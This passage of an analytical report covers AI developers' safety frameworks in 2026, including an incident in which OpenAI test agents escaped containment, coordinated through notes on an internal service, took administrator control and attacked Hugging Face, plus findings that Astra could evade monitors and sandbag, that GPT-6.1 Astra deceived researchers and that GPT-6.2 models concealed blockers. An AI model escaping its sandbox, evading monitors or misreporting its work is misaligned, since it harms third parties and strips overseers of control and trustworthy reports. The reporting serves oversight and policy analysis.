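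Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run that day. Mowshowitz had written in April that he expected Anthropic to find an excuse to carry on, and that he would publicly admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself. It is too early to say whether either measure will last long enough, or involve enough sacrifice, to meet his test.

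## OpenAI's safety framework and the agent breaches of 2026

OpenAI published its own promise to stop in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and had to interpret it in 2026. In August, it concluded that Astra, a model under development, might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked another company. OpenAI paused some of its training, strengthened its safeguards and released Astra 27 days after first announcing the danger.

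### The computing pledge and the first framework

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The promise was hard for outsiders to check because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had. It also covered only what the company had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more.

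OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not deny Leike's account, and replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Outsiders cannot calculate how far short of its promise OpenAI fell without the company's own figures.

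The Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated a model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would stop developing it if that risk was Critical.

### What the 2025 framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) tracks three kinds of AI capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

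The new version keeps only the two upper levels. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

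The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and appropriate security while developing it. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has.

Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with the old limit of Medium. The difference is smaller than that contrast suggests, because the 2023 limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the loss of the lower levels as a drawback because they gave readers a scale for comparing models. OpenAI said those levels had played no practical part in its work. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points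 out the more serious gap, which is that the framework does not specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical models.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may reject its advice or decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group has a formal role that OpenAI's well-being council lacked, but it cannot stop a release by itself.

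The framework's competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions do restrain OpenAI, and having to announce the change would at least let outsiders object. However, the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the behaviour of a careless company, a weakness it shares with Google's clause. Under the framework, the advisory group must also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so rivals' conduct could influence a release without any announcement.

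### Less time for tests

OpenAI introduced the framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, whereas one tester had six months to examine GPT-4.

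OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The framework takes the same approach, using automated tests for every model it covers and slower expert studies where the advisory group wants more evidence. Automation can save time without weakening a test, and much of a long review may be spent waiting. But automation is less useful for discovering dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the 2026 breaches arose from how agents behaved during the tests.

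### Warnings before the breach

Months before the breach, two employees told top executives by email that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report, made the exchange public in September.

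The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), another printing of the report, gives OpenAI's reply only in an AI-generated summary, as a commitment to safety and to prompt action on reported problems. The summarized reply does not address the emails. But OpenAI had already conceded part of the employees' concerns in August, when it acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

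The first known signs of trouble date from May. On 8 May an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task, needed material from the internet and tried to get round the restriction blocking its access. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software. Some had reached the internet by 26 May. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at around that time.

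A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the notes as a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut down the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

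### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents inferred that it might hold answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert.

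Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced its models' involvement on 21 July. OpenAI therefore learned that its models had spent days attacking Hugging Face after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do in the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that it never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that were in place for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

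That is a fair answer to anyone worried about using ChatGPT, but it also shows where the framework was weak. Most of its detailed safeguards apply when OpenAI releases a model or uses it widely in-house. When a model is tested with some safeguards switched off, the test environment has to contain whatever it does. The framework did require workload isolation and constant security monitoring for High models, and OpenAI had both, but neither was good enough.

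Constantin also points to a finding that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Better containment would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### What the evidence establishes

OpenAI asked METR, the research organisation that had compared the companies' frameworks, to investigate. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported.

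OpenAI allowed more outside scrutiny than most companies do. METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, 26 August, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings, the signs in May and the decision in June all fell outside that period, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report and on journalists for information about them.

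| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emails seen by the *New York Times* | Two employees had raised concerns about monitoring with executives | Whether the monitoring they wanted would have caught these agents |
| The workers' account to the newspaper | OpenAI added no security measures in response, if they are right | Whether executives had reasons besides the schedule |
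| OpenAI's statement of 18 August | Monitoring did not cover all runs with tools | Who decided that, and why |
| OpenAI's technical report | Staff noticed escapes in May and let a suspicious test continue in June | Whether a deadline influenced either decision |
| METR's investigation | How many agents took part, and how they worked together | Whether OpenAI should have acted before 7 July |

Most of the damaging facts come from OpenAI itself, so they are hard to dispute. The claim that the company put its release dates first rests on one newspaper's report of a private exchange. That report is good evidence of the executives' general attitude, since they were explaining themselves to colleagues, not to the public. It does not show that the on-call staff were thinking of a launch when they let the June test continue.

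OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, saying the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Hindsight is a reasonable defence for early May, when a few odd notes might have looked like a curiosity, but a much weaker one for 27 June, because responders had by then identified the message board and the movement through the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication even in early July. If so, some people at the company had the information, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

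Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI responded that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Either the hundreds of agents that attacked a real company were running workloads outside that category, or the monitoring missed them.

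### The August pause

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let this work resume case by case. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

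OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many other jobs involving Astra remained on hold.

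OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The on-call team in June had no such rule, and chose to let the test run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

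The pause is evidence that one company can slow down despite competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public accident, and stock market investors dislike accidents as well as delays. The pause was also partial and short, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

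After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The problem therefore cannot come entirely from OpenAI's management. Leading developers were all testing models that were better at breaking out than earlier ones, in environments they had designed for weaker models. That makes the breach easier to understand, but OpenAI still had warnings of its own.

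### How OpenAI justified releasing a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

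OpenAI's case covers two dangers, misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself. Against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests and kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. Other paying customers would get the model with tighter limits "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Against harmful actions by the model, it relied on better training, with monitoring as a second layer. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on both:

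| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyberattack requests that used tricks to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked surrounding systems instead of solving its task, in a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, and the second test covers the behaviour that had caused the breach. But Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the trick requests. OpenAI has further filters to catch those. It does not publish a figure for how much risk would be too much.

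The second layer had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI answers that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both points are relevant, but the reassurance relies on evaluations, and the tests showed that Astra could mislead an evaluator if it tried.

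Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on how the promise is read. OpenAI continued some work on Astra after 7 August, under tighter controls. Strictly speaking, the rule applies once a model is Critical, and by the time OpenAI made that rating official, it had described safeguards such as stronger isolation, encryption and constant monitoring. It could therefore argue that it had specified the safeguards and no longer needed to stop.

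In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI thus worked out what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release, when it had the most to lose from a demanding standard. To its credit, it disclosed the rating and did not use the competitor clause. It based its published argument for release on its own safeguards, not on what rivals were doing.

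### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled it. The newer model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the *New York Times* as reporting that OpenAI cancelled the model because it did not meet safety standards.

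OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that its safety tests could stop a product. Gangwar says the model was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help, so customers would have wanted it. The cost of withholding it was limited because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had a successor ready by mid-November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since one that deceives its users is a poor product. The decision is still welcome, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that worked perfectly.

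### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the beginning of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no details.

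Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see.

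OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach when it answered Forlini. The accounts may partly describe the same events, since an employee can tell an auditor something that company procedures forbid sharing. In that case, it would matter whether the procedures protected genuine secrets or kept the auditor from doing its job. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, but its silence leaves outsiders unable to judge. No public evidence shows that any of the three wrote the emails about monitoring.

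As with Timnit Gebru at Google and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI, the effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. According to the letter, current employees are afraid to speak up. OpenAI's own report had found that important information failed to reach its leaders in July, and fear among staff would make a repeat more likely. OpenAI could reassure them by giving METR, or another auditor, a written guarantee of access that does not depend on any one employee.

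### GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Eleven weeks after the first Critical rating, OpenAI was selling a second generation of models at a level its framework had treated as a reason to pause and reconsider.

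GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, this means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The framework requires stronger security at this level but no particular safeguard against the model's own behaviour. The next level, Critical, covers AI that fully automates research or makes it five times as fast for several months. At that level, OpenAI must again halt development until it has specified safeguards.

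OpenAI reported in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Failing to mention a missing file is far less serious than attacking another company, and OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce the problem. But the June decision to let a test continue had depended on staff understanding what their agents were doing, which is harder when a model omits awkward facts.

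## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security and began moving its classified work to other developers' models. Companies that loosen their own safety frameworks mostly face criticism, but here a government customer wanted Anthropic to drop a promise and could punish it for refusing.

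### Two limits in a usage policy

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers had looser terms than other customers, and by January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy that applied to them had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

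In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

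He objects to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved because he thinks today's AI is not reliable enough to power them. Still, he wrote that even these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic might therefore drop this limit as models improve, though better models would strengthen its case against surveillance.

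Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply, much as Amazon has to trust the customers of its facial recognition software.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, extended the demand to every AI contractor in a memo of 9 January 2026. The demand appeared in a section on "Responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

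Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped its old pause commitment, took effect. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its defence contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

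Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, Fortune (2026) reported. If that was true, accepting the limits would have barely restricted what it planned to do. The Pentagon offered new wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The two sides probably disagreed more about who would decide what counted as "surveillance" or "autonomous" in a doubtful case than about the two uses themselves.

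### The government's response

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have stopped defence contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to defence. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company.

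It is hard to say what business Anthropic lost. The Clearinghouse case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But the government argued in the district court that no agency had yet terminated a federal contract, and the judge replied that this was because she had blocked the orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about dealing with it.

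Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The court's order limited the damage, and the company still held a record share offering in November despite the dispute.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
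|---|---|---|
| Danger the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
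| Effect | Set this designation aside | Left this designation in force |

After the first two rulings, Anthropic could not supply the Pentagon but could still work with other agencies. MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. In April the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war.

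Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had no record of a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Its only justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Two days after signing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which suggests they did not believe the company was a saboteur.

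The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access or alter a model running on military systems. The government then cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with the next version instead.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the two-judge majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the majority held that the 2018 law applies regardless of a supplier's motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions indefinitely. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term,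 rather than for its views on AI regulation.

Both courts may be right about the label, since the laws define the danger differently. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Judge Lin's view. The D.C. Circuit's explanation plausibly accounts for the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude, but the Pentagon could have done that without declaring the company a security risk. That explanation also does not show why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

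Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling gives other AI companies a strong reason not to make such promises to the government.

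On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

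### Who should set the rules for military use

The government also had an argument that did not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei is not an elected official.

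Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because no army would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

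Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Anthropic was not trying to stop it from building autonomous weapons with someone else's model. The Pentagon had worked under both limits for about two years without recording a security concern. It also had plenty of willing suppliers in 2026. If every capable supplier had refused, the argument about elected authority would be much stronger, because the companies would have been deciding what the military could do.

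A rule that allows any lawful use also leaves a good deal to officials, who interpret the law themselves, often in secret. Amodei cites the purchase of personal data, which he believes is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Congress could settle the matter by deciding whether agencies may use AI in this way. Elected representatives would then be in charge, and companies would not have to trust the Pentagon's reading of the law.

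### What the limits allowed

Anthropic never promised to prohibit the use of Claude in war. Amodei's statement lists operational planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations among Claude's military uses, and he supports partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. The surveillance limit does not protect people abroad, since he also supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

A dispute over the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 helped worsen relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the use of its technology in the raid. Michael wrote that an executive's questions about a sensitive operation made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the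 Pentagon took action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The use of Claude in strikes on Iran raised similar questions. Amodei said this use did not violate the company's red lines, and he drew criticism for saying so. His answer is consistent with the wording of the red lines as long as people selected the targets, because a model can sort intelligence, suggest targets and help plan an attack without making any weapon fully autonomous.

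But that defence also shows how little the limit covers. An officer who hurriedly approves a long list of suggested targets may add little judgement of their own, and the limit does not specify how carefully anyone must check. Anthropic also cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it has to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that people made the decisions.

### Whether refusing changed anything

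By Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic's competitor xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon and Google was close to one, according to Common Dreams, citing the *New York Times*. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. By May, eight companies had agreements covering classified networks.

It is unclear whether any of those agreements contains an enforceable ban on both uses. Google's includes language advising against them but gives the company no veto. OpenAI's reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic had just lost the work to a competitor. The LawAI researcher who found OpenAI's terms firmer than Google's had seen only part of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty about its terms by publishing the rest.

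*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. The refusal therefore gave the Pentagon months of extra work, but for military use it mainly changed the supplier. The Pentagon could still obtain AI on terms much closer to what it wanted.

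Anthropic's stand had some effect outside the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. The lawsuits also made public the emails and threats from the negotiations. Other companies can now see how refusing might hurt them, which could encourage them to seek firmer legal protection or to give in.

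Anthropic had given up its pause commitment partly because competitors would carry on without it. Yet it kept its military limits after Hegseth told it that other vendors were available, perhaps because losing one customer, even the Pentagon, threatened the company less than falling behind in AI development. The two cases also differ morally, since a company can reasonably refuse to take part in something it cannot prevent.

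Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain as ethics-washing, because in February the company risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep a promise that its competitors showed little interest in matching. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and the refusal may well have improved its reputation.

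## Laws that turn company pledges into duties

Anthropic could defend its limits on military use only by giving up a customer. California, New York and the European Union have instead tried to make safety promises legally enforceable. Under their rules, a company writes its own safety framework, discloses at least part of it, and then has to follow it. Regulators can act if it does not, but the company still decides most of what it promises.

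### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A report by the governor's expert group then strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, built the report's findings into the new one, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

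The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework.

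The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could probably meet the outside testing requirement by explaining that it seldom uses outside testers. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

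A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. Staff who reasonably believe that their employer is creating a catastrophic danger can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power to act, and the company may not punish them for it. The law does not list outside auditors among these recipients, so it is doubtful that the protection would help someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

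### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul had complained that the original version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments bring the act close to California's law.

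New York kept a tighter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It dropped the original bill's third-party audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030.

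The Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, will run a new office to administer the Act. Large developers will help pay for the office, which has broad power to write rules. That power may turn out to be the biggest difference from California, because the department could require more than the Act now does without going back to the legislature.

### The EU's code of practice

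The EU started with a law, the AI Act of 2024, which obliges the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

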